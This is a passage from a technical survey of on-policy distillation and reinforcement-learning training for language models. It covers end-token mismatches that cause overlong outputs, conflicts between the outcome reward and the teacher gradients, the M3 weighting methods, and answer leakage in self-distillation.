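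Stable-OPD counters repetitive, overlong outputs by penalizing the student for drifting from a reference model and mixing complete, high-quality solutions into every batch. The added solutions limit how much of each batch can be the student's own repetitive text. Stable-OPD raised average accuracy by 7.2% compared with plain OPD.

### When the models disagree about how to stop

Endless responses can also have a much more ordinary cause, a mismatch in how the student and teacher end a response. A model finishes a response by writing an *end-of-sequence* (EOS) token, and many models have more than one. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *When EOS Tokens Disagree* that base students and chat-trained teachers often use different ones. For example, Qwen3's base models end with an end-of-text marker, while its chat-trained models prefer an end-of-turn marker.

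Suppose the student has finished its solution and gives the end-of-text marker a probability of 0.8. The teacher gives that marker 0.001 because it puts 0.9 on the end-of-turn marker. Stopping therefore gets a log-ratio of ln(0.001/0.8) ≈ −6.7, although the teacher would also have stopped there. If the training code adds the probabilities of both markers, the log-ratio becomes roughly ln(0.901/0.8) ≈ +0.12.

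Without that correction, the student's probability for its own marker fell from about 0.8 to nearly zero during training. The student couldn't easily switch to the teacher's marker either, because it gave that marker a probability of about $10^{-11}$ at the end of a response, and OPD on sampled tokens trains the student only on tokens it writes. A run of 200 steps with 64 rollouts each produces 12,800 responses, so at that probability the student would almost certainly never sample the teacher's marker.

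Yang and colleagues compared four fixes on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B as the teacher, the same two models as in Cui and colleagues' collapsed run. When they only told the decoder to stop at either marker, responses grew almost exactly as before. The other three fixes changed the scores or the available tokens:

- moving all of the teacher's stopping probability onto the student's own marker
- treating both markers as a single stop action in both models
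- leaving the student with only one marker to choose from

Each of these kept response length much closer to the teacher's. Combining the markers into one stop action also reduced length growth in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 students. The two Gemma models had identical lists of permitted end tokens but tended to use different ones, so comparing the configuration files would not have revealed the problem.

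In many of the inflated responses, the student reached the correct answer early and then repeated itself. A grader that accepts the last boxed answer may still mark such a response correct, but another widely used grader checks only the last 300 characters and can miss the answer. Some of the accuracy lost in a collapse may therefore come from the grading rule rather than from failed reasoning.

### Growth that remains after the fix

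Even with the correction, responses first grew before becoming shorter again, especially in the Llama and Gemma runs. Yang and colleagues offer a possible reason, which is that the token-level shortcut ignores the divergence that follows a token. Nothing follows a stop token, so the exact gradient gives stopping an advantage that the shortcut leaves out. For the stop token's logit, the missing push is

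$$\Delta_{\text{exact}} - \Delta_{\text{OPD}} = p\,C \ge 0$$

Here $p$ is the student's probability of stopping at this prefix, and $C$ is its expected total reverse KL after the next token. If $p = 0.1$ and $C = 5$, OPD leaves out an upward push of 0.5 toward stopping. As the student approaches the teacher, $C$ and the bias both shrink, which would fit growth in length that later reverses. The result describes only the difference between the two updates, so OPD can still raise the stopping probability if the teacher's immediate score favours stopping.

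A more serious failure appeared with K2-Horizon-7B. Its pretrained checkpoint already gave the teacher's stop marker some probability, and the model learned to use it during OPD. Later in the run, the probability of stopping fell toward zero again, and almost all responses reached the length limit. The same happened more gradually with the correction in place. Yang and colleagues did not determine the cause. This run lasted 400 steps, while their Qwen3, Llama and Gemma runs lasted 200, so those models might also fail if trained for longer.

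*SimpleOPD* reports a similar problem in larger students. Its teacher, SU-01, is a 30-billion-parameter model that can write more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning on a hard problem, while the longest student rollouts in training were 32,000 tokens. With direct OPD, a student called Intern-S2-Preview wrote longer and more repetitive responses as training went on. In one case, the student found the correct answer and then repeated the same self-check 972 times.

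Masking the end markers' scores helped, but truncation still rose sharply late in training. A KL penalty for moving away from the initial student, with a coefficient of 0.5, brought truncation close to zero.

| Intern-S2-Preview | ProofBench | AnswerBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before OPD | 21.7 | 76.0 | 88.3 |
| OPD with end markers masked | 38.1 | 77.6 | 95.0 |
| OPD with penalty toward initial student | 38.5 | 79.1 | 95.8 |
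| OPD with both | 44.5 | 80.1 | 95.0 |

In this case, part of the growth may come from the student correctly imitating the teacher rather than exploiting its scores. A teacher that normally reasons for 100,000 tokens can be expected to give an end marker after 20,000 tokens a low score, and a student that imitates it will reach its own token limit. The penalty keeps the student's responses closer to their original length. Cui and colleagues' collapsed run also had such a penalty, but its coefficient was only 0.001.

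### Incentive or implementation fault

The comparison of the four fixes provides the strongest evidence for an implementation fault. Changing only how end markers were handled largely removed the growth, on the same pair of models that Cui and colleagues used to demonstrate reward hacking. They did not test for a marker mismatch, so the fault may have caused a good part of the collapse in their experiments.

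The warm-up result doesn't settle the question, because fine-tuning on complete solutions reduces repetition but can also teach the student to stop the way the teacher does. In K2-Horizon, the fine-tuned checkpoint already tended to stop with the same marker as the teacher, and ordinary on-policy distillation (OPD) from that checkpoint didn't collapse.

The effect of masking truncated rollouts is harder to explain by the mismatch alone. With masking, only finished responses contribute to the loss, and each contains the end marker that the teacher penalises. If the mismatch were the whole cause, the student should still have lost the ability to stop, but Cui and colleagues report that the run recovered. The recovery may have been incomplete, since only about 10% of the sampled responses contributed to the loss.

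A mismatch could also distort the ranking from before training, because finished responses carry the penalty and truncated ones don't. A score of −6.7 on the last token lowers the average by 0.067 for a 100-token response, but by only 0.006 for a response of 1,180 tokens, the untrained student's mean length. This could move very short responses down the ranking, but it seems too small to explain why repetitive text ranked highest.

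A mismatch in end markers is unlikely to explain the growth in response length in some other runs. In K2-Horizon and *SimpleOPD*, the growth returned after a correction. Wang and colleagues found overlong responses with a chat-trained student and teacher from the same Qwen3 family, whose released models have the same list of end markers. They also found a failure in which responses became too short, whereas a suppressed end marker should make them longer.

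Some evidence also suggests that responses can lengthen without dilution. Yang and colleagues averaged the loss over all tokens in a batch, so padding one response did not specifically weaken the penalty on its own mistakes, but responses in their uncorrected runs grew longer anyway. Dilution could still be a cause in code that averages the loss within each response, as Cui and colleagues did.

The mismatch in end markers probably explains much of the length growth when a base student learns from a chat-trained teacher. The teacher's high scores for repetition seem to be a separate problem, and can prolong a collapse once the student has stopped finishing its responses. Rerunning Cui and colleagues' experiment with matched end markers would separate the two problems more clearly. The existing corrected run on that student-teacher pair is a milder test because it used about half as many rollouts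 and a learning rate ten times smaller.

### Why fresh rollouts were not protective

These collapses all occurred with fresh responses from the student, which seems to contradict Tiapkin and colleagues' finding that fresh responses prevented teacher hacking. The results differ partly because Tiapkin and colleagues used short texts, which left little room for a loop. Their students and teachers had also trained on oracle responses beforehand, so the two probably formatted and ended responses in similar ways. This shared training resembles the warm-up that prevented the collapse in Cui and colleagues' experiment.

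Low diversity was the main cause of the hacking in their experiment, and fresh responses can also lose diversity as the student changes. Cui and colleagues measured how similar a student's responses to the same problem were by counting the character edits needed to turn one into another. The responses became more alike in both runs, but much more so in the run that collapsed.

In OPD the student writes its own training data, so a bad habit that scores well, such as repetition, takes up more of each new batch. This can't happen with a fixed dataset, because nothing the student does changes it. The two groups therefore used opposite remedies, each adding something its training data lacked. Tiapkin and colleagues supplemented their fixed dataset with fresh responses, while Luo and colleagues, whose student was already training on fresh responses, added fixed solutions.

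### Whether an outcome reward would prevent it

All the OPD runs described so far in this section used the teacher's scores without an outcome reward, so they can't show directly whether a verifier would have prevented the collapse.

Evidence from runs with both rewards is limited and not very encouraging. In KDRL, even a small increase in the weight on the teacher's scores made responses lengthen quickly. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on grade-school mathematics problems with a weighted sum of the two losses in *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*. The outcome reward rose at first, but the weighted-sum baselines collapsed by step 500. Their teacher was a frozen copy of the student that had been shown the answer, and they attribute the collapse mainly to the relative size of the two gradients. The experiment therefore doesn't test padding or repetition specifically,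 but it does show that including an outcome reward is not enough to keep training stable.

A verifier should help when some rollouts in a group succeed and the padded ones fail, because GRPO then gives the padded responses a negative advantage. But when every rollout fails, only the teacher's scores distinguish them. Cui and colleagues' collapsed student started at 0.2% accuracy on AIME, and at that rate about 98% of groups of eight would contain no correct response. Training problems are often easier than AIME, but a very weak student would still get little help from the verifier when repetition begins to spread. The usual GRPO loss also divides by response length, so a negative advantage penalizes each token less in a long response.

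An outcome reward may even reinforce padding. After training, that student answered 5.4% of the AIME problems correctly, although only 0.6% of its responses ended before the limit. At least 4.8% of its responses must therefore have contained a correct answer and still run to the limit. Grading with the same rule during training would have given these responses an outcome reward of 1, making the text after the answer more likely along with the answer. Giving truncated responses a reward of 0 would avoid this, but it would create pressure to stop only in groups where another response is both correct and complete.

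## When the two training signals differ in size or direction

An outcome reward can limit a teacher's bias only if it has enough influence on the update. That influence depends on both the weight between the two losses and their gradients, which can differ in length by a factor of thousands and may point in opposite directions. Jiang and colleagues, whose weighted-sum runs collapsed on grade-school mathematics, worked out what happens in a single training step.

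### Adding the gradients

Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_R + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_D$$

where $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the GRPO loss and $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the distillation loss, a divergence between student and teacher. Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the teacher, whereas in Xiaomi's formula it was the weight on the outcome advantage. Let $g_R$ and $g_D$ be the gradients of the two losses with respect to the student's parameters. The *norm ratio* compares their lengths:

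$$\kappa = \frac{\|g_R\|}{\|g_D\|}$$

The cosine of the angle $\varphi$ between the two training signals measures how closely their directions align. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

A step of size $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta[(1-\alpha)g_R + \alpha g_D]$. If the step is small, the distillation loss changes by the inner product of this movement with $g_D$:

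$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_D \approx -\eta\big[\alpha\|g_D\|^2 + (1-\alpha)\langle g_D, g_R\rangle\big] = -\eta\,\|g_D\|^2\,\big[\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\kappa\cos\varphi\big]$$

The loss rises when the last bracket is negative, which happens when

$$\cos\varphi < -\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\,\kappa}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the cosine threshold is $-1/\kappa$. It is −0.01 (about 90.6 degrees) at $\kappa = 100$ and −0.0002 (about 90.01 degrees) at $\kappa = 5{,}000$. Two random directions in a space of 25 million dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.0002, so at $\kappa = 5{,}000$ chance alone could make the distillation loss rise on many steps.

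In Jiang and colleagues' runs with Qwen models, $\kappa$ was usually between 3,400 and 4,000, and the cosine averaged −0.009. At $\kappa = 3{,}400$, the bracket is 0.5 − 15.3 = −14.8, so the distillation loss rises about 30 times as fast as the teacher's term alone would lower it. At $\kappa = 100$, the bracket would be +0.05, and the loss would still fall, but slowly. The distillation loss did rise during training on Qwen3-1.7B, even though the objective included it. They call this *magnitude drowning*.

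By the same calculation, the teacher's gradient slows the decrease in the outcome loss by a fraction of only $\alpha|\cos\varphi|/((1-\alpha)\kappa)$, which is about three parts in a million here. A teacher gradient this small can hardly harm the outcome reward directly. Drowning can therefore explain why the student stops learning from the teacher, but not, by itself, why the reward collapses.

### Opposition at single tokens

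GRPO applies one advantage to the whole rollout, while the teacher provides a separate target at each position. The two gradients can be closely aligned at some tokens and point in opposite directions at others, even when they are nearly orthogonal overall.

In the earlier example, the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the teacher gives them 0.25, 0.6 and 0.15. If the student wrote the first token in a correct rollout with an advantage of 1.73, GRPO pushes the three logits by 1.73 × (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) = (+0.87, −0.52, −0.35). Distillation, in the forward-KL form that Jiang and colleagues use for their analysis, pushes them by the teacher's probabilities minus the student's, (−0.25, +0.30, −0.05). The inner product of the two pushes is −0.36, so they conflict. If the student had written the second token instead, the inner product would be +0.60. In a wrong rollout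 the advantage is negative, so the signs of both inner products flip.

Jiang and colleagues make this comparison in terms of the model's parameters, using a score $K_{DR}(n)$, which is the inner product of the gradients that the two losses produce at position $n$. A negative score means conflict. Across the models and datasets they measured, between 37% and 46% of positions conflicted, with a mean of about 41%. Random signs would give 50%, so the teacher's update agrees with the outcome update at single tokens only slightly more often than chance. This is consistent with the near-zero cosines that Armandpour and colleagues found by a different method.

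Many of these conflicts are weak. Across the 8,492 tokens in 30 correct rollouts from Qwen3-1.7B, 61% of the scores were too close to zero to class as positive or negative, 29% were clearly negative and 10% were clearly positive. Jiang and colleagues then applied a single update and measured how the log-probability of the student's own tokens changed. At the clearly negative positions, it rose by 0.00073 after an outcome-only update and by 0.00003 after a teacher-only update, but fell by 0.00024 after the mixed update. They take the drop as confirmation that conflict suppresses tokens from correct solutions. But to first order, a blend of two updates that each raise a probability must raise it too. The drop must therefore come from something the theory leaves out, such as curvature, the optimiser or noise, so the test only partly supports the theory.

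Conflict also depends on whether the rollout is correct. In 208 rollouts from a 0.6-billion-parameter student, the cosine between the outcome-reward and teacher gradients averaged +0.14 on wrong rollouts and −0.11 on correct ones. This is likely because the teacher's update tends to lower the probability of whatever the student wrote, while the outcome reward lowers it only when the answer is wrong. If these averages stay fixed while accuracy $p$ rises, the overall mean is $0.14(1-p) - 0.11p$, which turns negative above 56% accuracy. By this estimate, a teacher's updates can agree with the outcome reward early in training but oppose it once the student solves most problems.

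### When every rollout gets the same reward

When every rollout in a group gets the same reward, GRPO's advantages are zero, so $g_R$ and $\kappa$ are zero for that prompt. The prompt's whole update then comes from the teacher gradient, even if that gradient would be thousands of times too small to matter when $g_R$ is nonzero.

Jiang and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism by which this could lead to a collapse. In their account, repeated conflict makes successful responses less likely and rollouts more alike. More groups then have identical outcomes, so the outcome reward provides less correction and the student drifts further under the teacher's influence. If the student ends up failing nearly every problem, few groups contain a success that could correct it. Only the step from identical rewards to zero advantages follows strictly from the formulas.

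Groups with identical outcomes are common in healthy runs too. A student that solves a problem 90% of the time gets four correct rollouts out of four about 66% of the time. In runs that trained well, Shi and colleagues found that about 65% of groups of four had identical outcomes on average. As those runs progressed, the share of all-wrong groups fell and the share of all-correct groups rose. Developers should monitor the two shares separately, since only a growing share of all-wrong groups suggests a collapse.

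In Jiang and colleagues' run on Qwen3-1.7B, the reward stayed near zero for the last 200 steps even though the teacher could see the answer. Their loss function may be part of the reason. It caps the divergence at 0.05 per token, and a capped token contributes no gradient, so the student gets no correction from the teacher at the tokens where their predictions differ most.

### The M3 methods

To deal with both the size and the direction of the gradients, Jiang and colleagues propose a family of methods called M3. Each method starts from the same three steps:

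1. At every position, compute how each loss would change the logits, and rescale both changes to length 1.
2. Compute $K_{DR}(n)$ to see whether the two changes agree once the model converts them into parameter updates.
3. Set a separate teacher weight $\alpha_n$ for the position.

M3-Select and M3-Soft give the outcome reward the remaining weight, $1-\alpha_n$, and add the two changes together. M3-Select sets $\alpha_n$ by a hard rule. The teacher's weight is $\alpha_{\max}$ where the score is zero or positive and 0 where it is negative, so a conflicting position gets the full outcome update. M3-Soft varies the weight smoothly with the cosine $\cos\varphi_n$ at that position:

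$$\alpha_n = \alpha_{\max}\,\sigma(b\cos\varphi_n)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and $b$ controls how sharply the weight changes. With $b = 1$, the weight is 27% of $\alpha_{\max}$ at a cosine of −1, 50% at 0 and 73% at +1.

M3-EG first takes a trial step in the direction of the weighted teacher changes and computes the outcome gradient there. It then returns to the original parameters and applies only that outcome gradient, at full weight. The teacher signal therefore affects where the outcome gradient is computed but is not added to the update.

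Simpler remedies don't solve the size problem. GradNorm, an established method for balancing several losses, adjusts one global weight until the weighted gradients have equal length. This requires $\alpha = \kappa/(1+\kappa)$, so at $\kappa = 3{,}400$ the outcome reward has a weight of about 0.03%, which almost turns reinforcement learning off. PCGrad removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other, but this shortens both by the same factor and leaves $\kappa$ unchanged.

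### What the experiments support

The main experiments used four students with 1 to 1.8 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen3, Qwen2.5, InternLM2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. The tasks were two sets of arithmetic word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP, and the multiple-choice science questions in ARC-Challenge. As described earlier, the teacher was a frozen copy of the student that was given the answer. The comparison included GRPO, GradNorm, the plain mix with $\alpha = 0.5$, and two other ways of combining outcome checks with self-distillation, RLSD and SDPO.

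The training rewards below are a selection, averaged over the last steps of each run. The Llama runs lasted 100 steps and the Qwen3-1.7B runs lasted 500. MATH is a set of competition problems.

| Method | Llama, SVAMP | Llama, GSM8K | Qwen3, GSM8K | Qwen3, MATH | Qwen3, SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 0.072 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.900 |
| Plain mix | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.000 | 0.448 | 0.170 |
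| GradNorm | 0.038 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.973 |
| M3-Select | 0.488 | 0.597 | 0.809 | 0.367 | 0.943 |
| M3-Soft | 0.822 | 0.647 | 0.866 | 0.523 | 0.950 |

On SVAMP with Llama, M3-Soft reached 0.822, while GRPO alone reached 0.072 and the plain mix 0.000. Jiang and colleagues use the 0.072 run to illustrate drowning, but that run had no teacher signal, so neither signal could drown out the other. GRPO alone also failed in three of the other four columns. On GSM8K with Qwen3, GRPO alone collapsed at step 412 and the plain mix at step 221, so adding the teacher may have sped up a collapse that would have happened without it. On MATH, the plain mix avoided collapse, but GRPO alone did not.

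A simpler explanation for many of these collapses is that the learning rate, $5\times10^{-5}$, was too high. When Jiang and colleagues let every method also use rates of 1 to $2\times10^{-5}$ and kept each method's most accurate checkpoint, GRPO answered 73.0% of the SVAMP test questions correctly with Llama, the plain mix 72.2% and M3-Soft 75.0%. GRPO and M3-Soft had differed by 0.75 in training reward, but their accuracies differed by 2 points. With InternLM, the plain mix was 8.8 points more accurate than GRPO on GSM8K and 6.2 points less accurate on SVAMP.

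By this best-checkpoint measure, M3-Soft beat the strongest baseline in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task and tied in the other. The measure is generous, because Jiang and colleagues chose checkpoints by the same test accuracy they report, and M3-Soft had an extra search over its settings. Its lead on GSM8K with Qwen3 was 0.07 points. M3-Soft also collapsed in two of three Llama runs on GSM8K at the higher learning rate.

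Detecting conflict is also a doubtful explanation for the gains. M3-Soft usually worked best with $b$ at 0.5 or 1, where the gate treats agreeing and conflicting tokens fairly similarly. One of its largest gains, on SVAMP with Qwen2.5, came with $b = 0.1$ and $\alpha_{\max} = 0.001$. At those values the teacher's weight is about 0.0005 at every position, which makes the method almost pure reinforcement learning with rescaled updates, so the rescaling may account for most of that gain. M3-Select, which relies most on the sign of the conflict score, did better than M3-Soft on GSM8K in the long Llama run but much worse in several other settings.

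As an empirical guideline, Jiang and colleagues recommend estimating $\kappa$ in a ten-step trial and using M3-Select above 5,000, M3-Soft between 1,000 and 5,000, and the plain mix below 1,000. But their average values ran from 1,423 to 12,705, so they never tested the lowest range, and the only values well above 5,000 came from the two Llama arithmetic settings where GRPO also failed. Qwen3 on GSM8K averaged 3,404 and still collapsed in the long run, although $\kappa$ passed 5,000 about 20 steps before the collapse. They also averaged $\kappa$ over the plain-mix runs themselves, so a high value could partly result from a collapse.

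### When the outcome reward adds little

Shi and colleagues found the opposite imbalance. Their baseline adds a GRPO loss with weight $\lambda$ to ordinary OPD. The teacher was trained with reinforcement learning and was not given the answers. The distillation loss compares the student and teacher on the student's 16 most probable tokens at each position. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token, without adjusting for response length.

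The outcome reward raised the final average by only 0.04 points for the 4-billion-parameter student and 0.09 for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Scores on individual benchmarks changed more, but in both directions. For the larger student, the AIME 2025 score fell by 2.7 points, while the AIME 2024 and November 2025 HMMT scores each rose by 1.5. Each competition has 30 problems, so changes of this size are probably noise.

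Shi and colleagues attribute the result to how little information the outcome reward carries. It acts only on tokens the student sampled, and about two thirds of groups provide no information. They also note that training on outcomes alone takes far more steps to reach similar accuracy, while these runs lasted only 140 and 160 steps. The experiment doesn't rule out that a larger $\lambda$ or a longer run would have helped, because they don't report $\lambda$ or try several values.

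### What sets the balance

In Jiang and colleagues' set-up, the gradient from the outcome reward was thousands of times larger than the gradient from the teacher, yet in Shi and colleagues' set-up, the outcome reward had almost no effect. Several differences between the set-ups could explain this.

The distance between student and teacher probably matters most. The teacher's push on the logits is the difference between two sets of probabilities, so it shrinks to zero as the models agree. The outcome push contains no such difference and need not shrink. Jiang and colleagues' teacher had the student's starting weights, and it already agreed with the student at most positions in the student's text. When they compared the models on reference solutions instead, the mean distillation loss rose from 0.098 to 0.810 and the median $\kappa$ fell from 388 to 68. However, the share of wrong rollouts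 on which the gradients opposed each other also rose, from 16% to 57%. Shi and colleagues' larger student started almost 30 points below its teacher, so it had much more to learn from the teacher.

Changing the loss can change $\kappa$ even if the models stay the same. Jiang and colleagues used a Jensen-Shannon divergence. When the student and teacher nearly agree, its gradient is a quarter of the forward KL's, so switching to the forward KL would cut $\kappa$ to about a quarter. Removing the 0.05 cap would probably lower $\kappa$ further. On the outcome side, dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges the advantages.

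How each loss is averaged over length also affects $\kappa$. If code sums the outcome loss over a 1,000-token response but averages the distillation loss, $\kappa$ is 1,000 times larger than if it averaged both at the same weight. Even when both are averages, Jiang and colleagues argue that $\kappa$ should grow with the square root of the response length, so a response four times as long would double it. In their model, the distillation gradients at different positions are unrelated and partly cancel, while the outcome gradient keeps its size. This is only a heuristic, because the outcome gradient is also an average over tokens, and its terms may partly cancel too.

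The ratio also depends on the measurement method. For the 0.6-billion-parameter student, $\kappa$ was about 3,400 in the training runs, almost nine times the median of 388 in the analysis of separate rollouts. A threshold of 5,000 from one codebase may therefore be of little use in another.

Finally, a long gradient may not move the student far over a whole run if its direction keeps changing. Suppose the outcome gradient has length 10 but points in an unrelated direction at each step, while the teacher's has length 1 and always points the same way. Over 100 steps, the outcome updates move the parameters a distance of about 10 × √100 = 100, and the teacher's updates move them 1 × 100 = 100. Since $\kappa$ describes a single step, it overstates the influence of a noisy outcome reward. This fits the earlier explanation of why KDRL's very small teacher weight had a clear effect.

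### Tuning and annealing the weight

Xu and colleagues tested the weight more systematically than Shi's or Jiang's group did, comparing three fixed values of $\beta$, which multiplies the teacher's term. At 0.001, response length grew steadily, but the student made little use of the teacher. At 0.005, outcome reward fell, as mentioned earlier, probably because responses hit the length limit. The default of 0.002 lay between these extremes.

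Their annealed schedule lowers the weight by a fixed amount $\delta$ at each step until it reaches a minimum:

$$\beta = \max(\beta_{\text{init}} - \delta\cdot\text{step},\ \beta_{\min})$$

With $\delta = 0.00005$, the fall from 0.005 to 0.001 takes 80 steps. The annealed run ended with responses about as long as the 0.002 run's, but fewer of its responses hit the limit. Its average score was only 0.4 points higher, which could be noise.

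The right scale varies a lot even within that one paper. For the student with no prior reasoning training, the weight started at 0.2, forty times higher, and fell to 0.002 over about 250 of the 480 steps. Annealing did better than GRPO or OPD alone for this student, but there was no fixed-weight run for comparison, so the schedule itself may have contributed nothing.

There are good reasons to expect some benefit from annealing the teacher's weight. A weak student rarely succeeds, so most groups provide no outcome signal early on, and the teacher can provide a signal when they don't. Later, if Jiang and colleagues' estimate holds, the teacher's signal begins to oppose the outcome reward on average. But the teacher's gradient already shrinks as the student approaches the teacher, so a fixed weight has some of the same effect. This may be why the measured gain was small.

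No single weight can remove the opposition at individual tokens. At a conflicting position in a correct rollout, the teacher's push outweighs the outcome reward's when

$$\alpha\,|K_{DR}(n)| > (1-\alpha)\,K_{RR}(n)$$

where $K_{RR}(n)$ is the squared length of the outcome gradient at that position. Lowering $\alpha$ means that this happens at fewer positions, but it also weakens the teacher where its advice is useful. A schedule based on the step number has the same limitation, because at any given step it applies the same weight to correct and wrong rollouts, even though the measured cosines have opposite signs on them.

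## Teachers that have been shown the answer

The privileged teacher in Jiang and colleagues' runs was a copy of the student. Training on the scores of such a teacher is called *on-policy self-distillation* (OPSD), which became popular in early 2026 because it needs no stronger model. Its weakness is that the teacher predicts each token with access to the answer, which the student doesn't have.

### How a model can teach itself

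*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) motivates the method by comparing it to a learner who studies a worked solution instead of guessing again. The student sees only the problem $x$ and writes a rollout. The same model then receives the problem, a reference solution $r$ and a request to write a new solution of its own. Instead of letting it write, the training code has it score the student's rollout, as in ordinary OPD. *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes the loss for a rollout $y$ as

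$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_T(\cdot\mid x,r,y_{<t})\,\|\,P_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

where $P_T$ and $P_S$ are the same model with and without $r$. This is a forward KL at each position, measured on the student's own prefixes. Other versions use the reverse KL or a Jensen-Shannon divergence.

Scoring a rollout takes one extra pass through the model, which takes much less compute than generating it. The student and teacher share a tokenizer, so mismatched tokens don't cause false penalties. Like other teachers, this teacher still gives a signal when every rollout fails, as long as a reference solution exists.

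Plain OPSD uses the verifier only beforehand, to filter the reference solutions. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses outcomes to choose what the teacher is given. In its method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a successful rollout becomes the reference solution for failed rollouts in the same group. On programming problems, the teacher can also receive error messages and failed tests.

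In one example, the student wrote a function that lists the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback was not to include $n$. The model was given this feedback in its prompt, but no corrected program. It gave low scores to the few tokens that set the range, where the error was, and left the scores of the other tokens almost unchanged.

### Where self-distillation works

Hübotter and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Instruct, on questions from four sciences and on a tool-use task. After five hours of training, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. Olmo scored 80.0 in chemistry with SDPO and 56.7 with GRPO, and this gap accounts for about 70% of the total difference across the ten combinations of model and task. GRPO did better in three of the ten, including biology with both models.

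On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many rollouts.

SDPO's responses on the science and tool-use tasks were also less than a third as long as GRPO's on average. On one chemistry question, the GRPO-trained model wrote 5,549 tokens, used "Wait" 25 times and chose the wrong option. The SDPO-trained model chose the correct option in 764 tokens. Hübotter and colleagues take this as evidence that much of the hesitation in long responses is superficial.

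SDPO depends on how well the model can use the information it is given. Its lead over GRPO grew with model size among the Qwen3 models, and it did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Hübotter and colleagues also tried a weighted sum of the GRPO and SDPO advantages, with a weight of 0.9 on GRPO's. The sum clearly beat SDPO alone on a 0.6-billion-parameter student but did slightly worse than SDPO alone at 8 billion parameters. This is the pattern to expect if the outcome reward mainly compensates for an unreliable teacher.

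### The part of the loss the student cannot reduce

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, argue that OPSD has a flaw that a better student would not fix. A student that cannot see $r$ can at best match $\bar P_T$, the average of the teacher's predictions over all the reference solutions that might go with the problem. The expected loss at one position splits into the distance to that average and a remainder:

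$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[D_{\text{KL}}(P_T(\cdot\mid r)\,\|\,P_S)\big] = D_{\text{KL}}(\bar P_T\,\|\,P_S) + I(Y_t;R\mid X,Y_{<t})$$

This follows from inserting $\bar P_T/\bar P_T$ inside the logarithm and separating the two factors. The remainder is the *mutual information* between the next token and the reference solution, which measures how much the teacher's prediction depends on which solution it saw. It does not contain the student's probabilities, so changing the student cannot reduce it.

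Suppose the student has to write a number it can't yet compute. Given its context, the answer is equally likely to be 4 or 7. The teacher gives probability 0.9 to the number in its reference solution and 0.1 to the other. As before, the forward KL pushes each logit by the teacher's probability minus the student's.

| Stage | Student's probabilities for 4, 7 and anything else | Push when the reference says 4 | Push when it says 7 | Average push |
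|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | +0.85, +0.05, −0.90 | +0.05, +0.85, −0.90 | +0.45, +0.45, −0.90 |
| Late | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | +0.40, −0.40, 0 | −0.40, +0.40, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Early on, both kinds of example teach the student to rule out the impossible numbers. After that, the average push is zero, but each example still pushes the student by 0.40 toward its own answer. The loss stays at 0.37, which is the mutual information in this case.

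Yang and colleagues conclude that training has two phases. At first, the useful push toward the average teacher dominates and accuracy rises quickly. Later, only the answer-specific noise is left. This noise averages to zero, but the optimiser updates on one batch at a time, so the errors need not cancel during training.

Real datasets usually have only one reference solution per problem, so the student can also lower its training loss by memorising answers. If it can tell the two problems apart by their wording, it can memorise 4 for one and 7 for the other. Yang and colleagues use the term *privileged-information leakage* for cases where the model's parameters come to store associations between problems and their solutions.

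The argument is sound, but it can't be the whole explanation. Ordinary fine-tuning on human-written text also leaves a loss that no model can remove, and each example pushes the model toward its own continuation, yet such training doesn't normally collapse within a few dozen steps.

### References to a solution the student never saw

Yang and colleagues tested OPSD on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a vision-language model. Validation accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. Over 100 steps, the model increasingly referred to information that was not in its prompt. One response, about a sample of prices, cited a "reference solution" that the model had not been given. The model assumed nine values because this solution supposedly used nine, and later began to doubt its own calculation because the solution's answer was supposedly "No". The divergence from the teacher stopped falling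 after the first few steps, whereas it fell steadily under OPD with an ordinary external teacher.

Restricting the comparison to fewer tokens didn't prevent the leakage. Leakage was worst when the student trained only on the teacher's most probable token, which depends entirely on the reference solution. It was mildest when the loss covered only the student's most probable token, but even then it increased.

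The student probably learns the phrase "reference solution" from the average of the teachers, not from the answer-specific noise. A teacher whose prompt contains a reference solution may mention one regardless of what the solution is. If it gives the word "reference" a probability of 2% at some point for every $r$, then $\bar P_T$ is also 2%, and a student that perfectly matches the average will write the word there 2% of the time. The most visible symptom would then come from the part of the loss that the student can reduce. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports that another group attributes OPSD's failures in mathematics to the student learning such an average.

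The learning rate may also partly explain the speed of the decline. In Yang and colleagues' main comparison, OPSD used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, following its original implementation, and GRPO used $10^{-6}$. If the leakage runs also used $10^{-5}$, a lower rate might have delayed the peak well beyond step 20.

### Letting the outcome set the direction

Yang and colleagues' remedy is reinforcement learning with self-distillation (RLSD). The outcome reward decides whether each token's probability goes up or down, and the teacher only affects by how much. With $R_t$ as the teacher log-ratio and $\hat A$ as the rollout's GRPO advantage, each token gets

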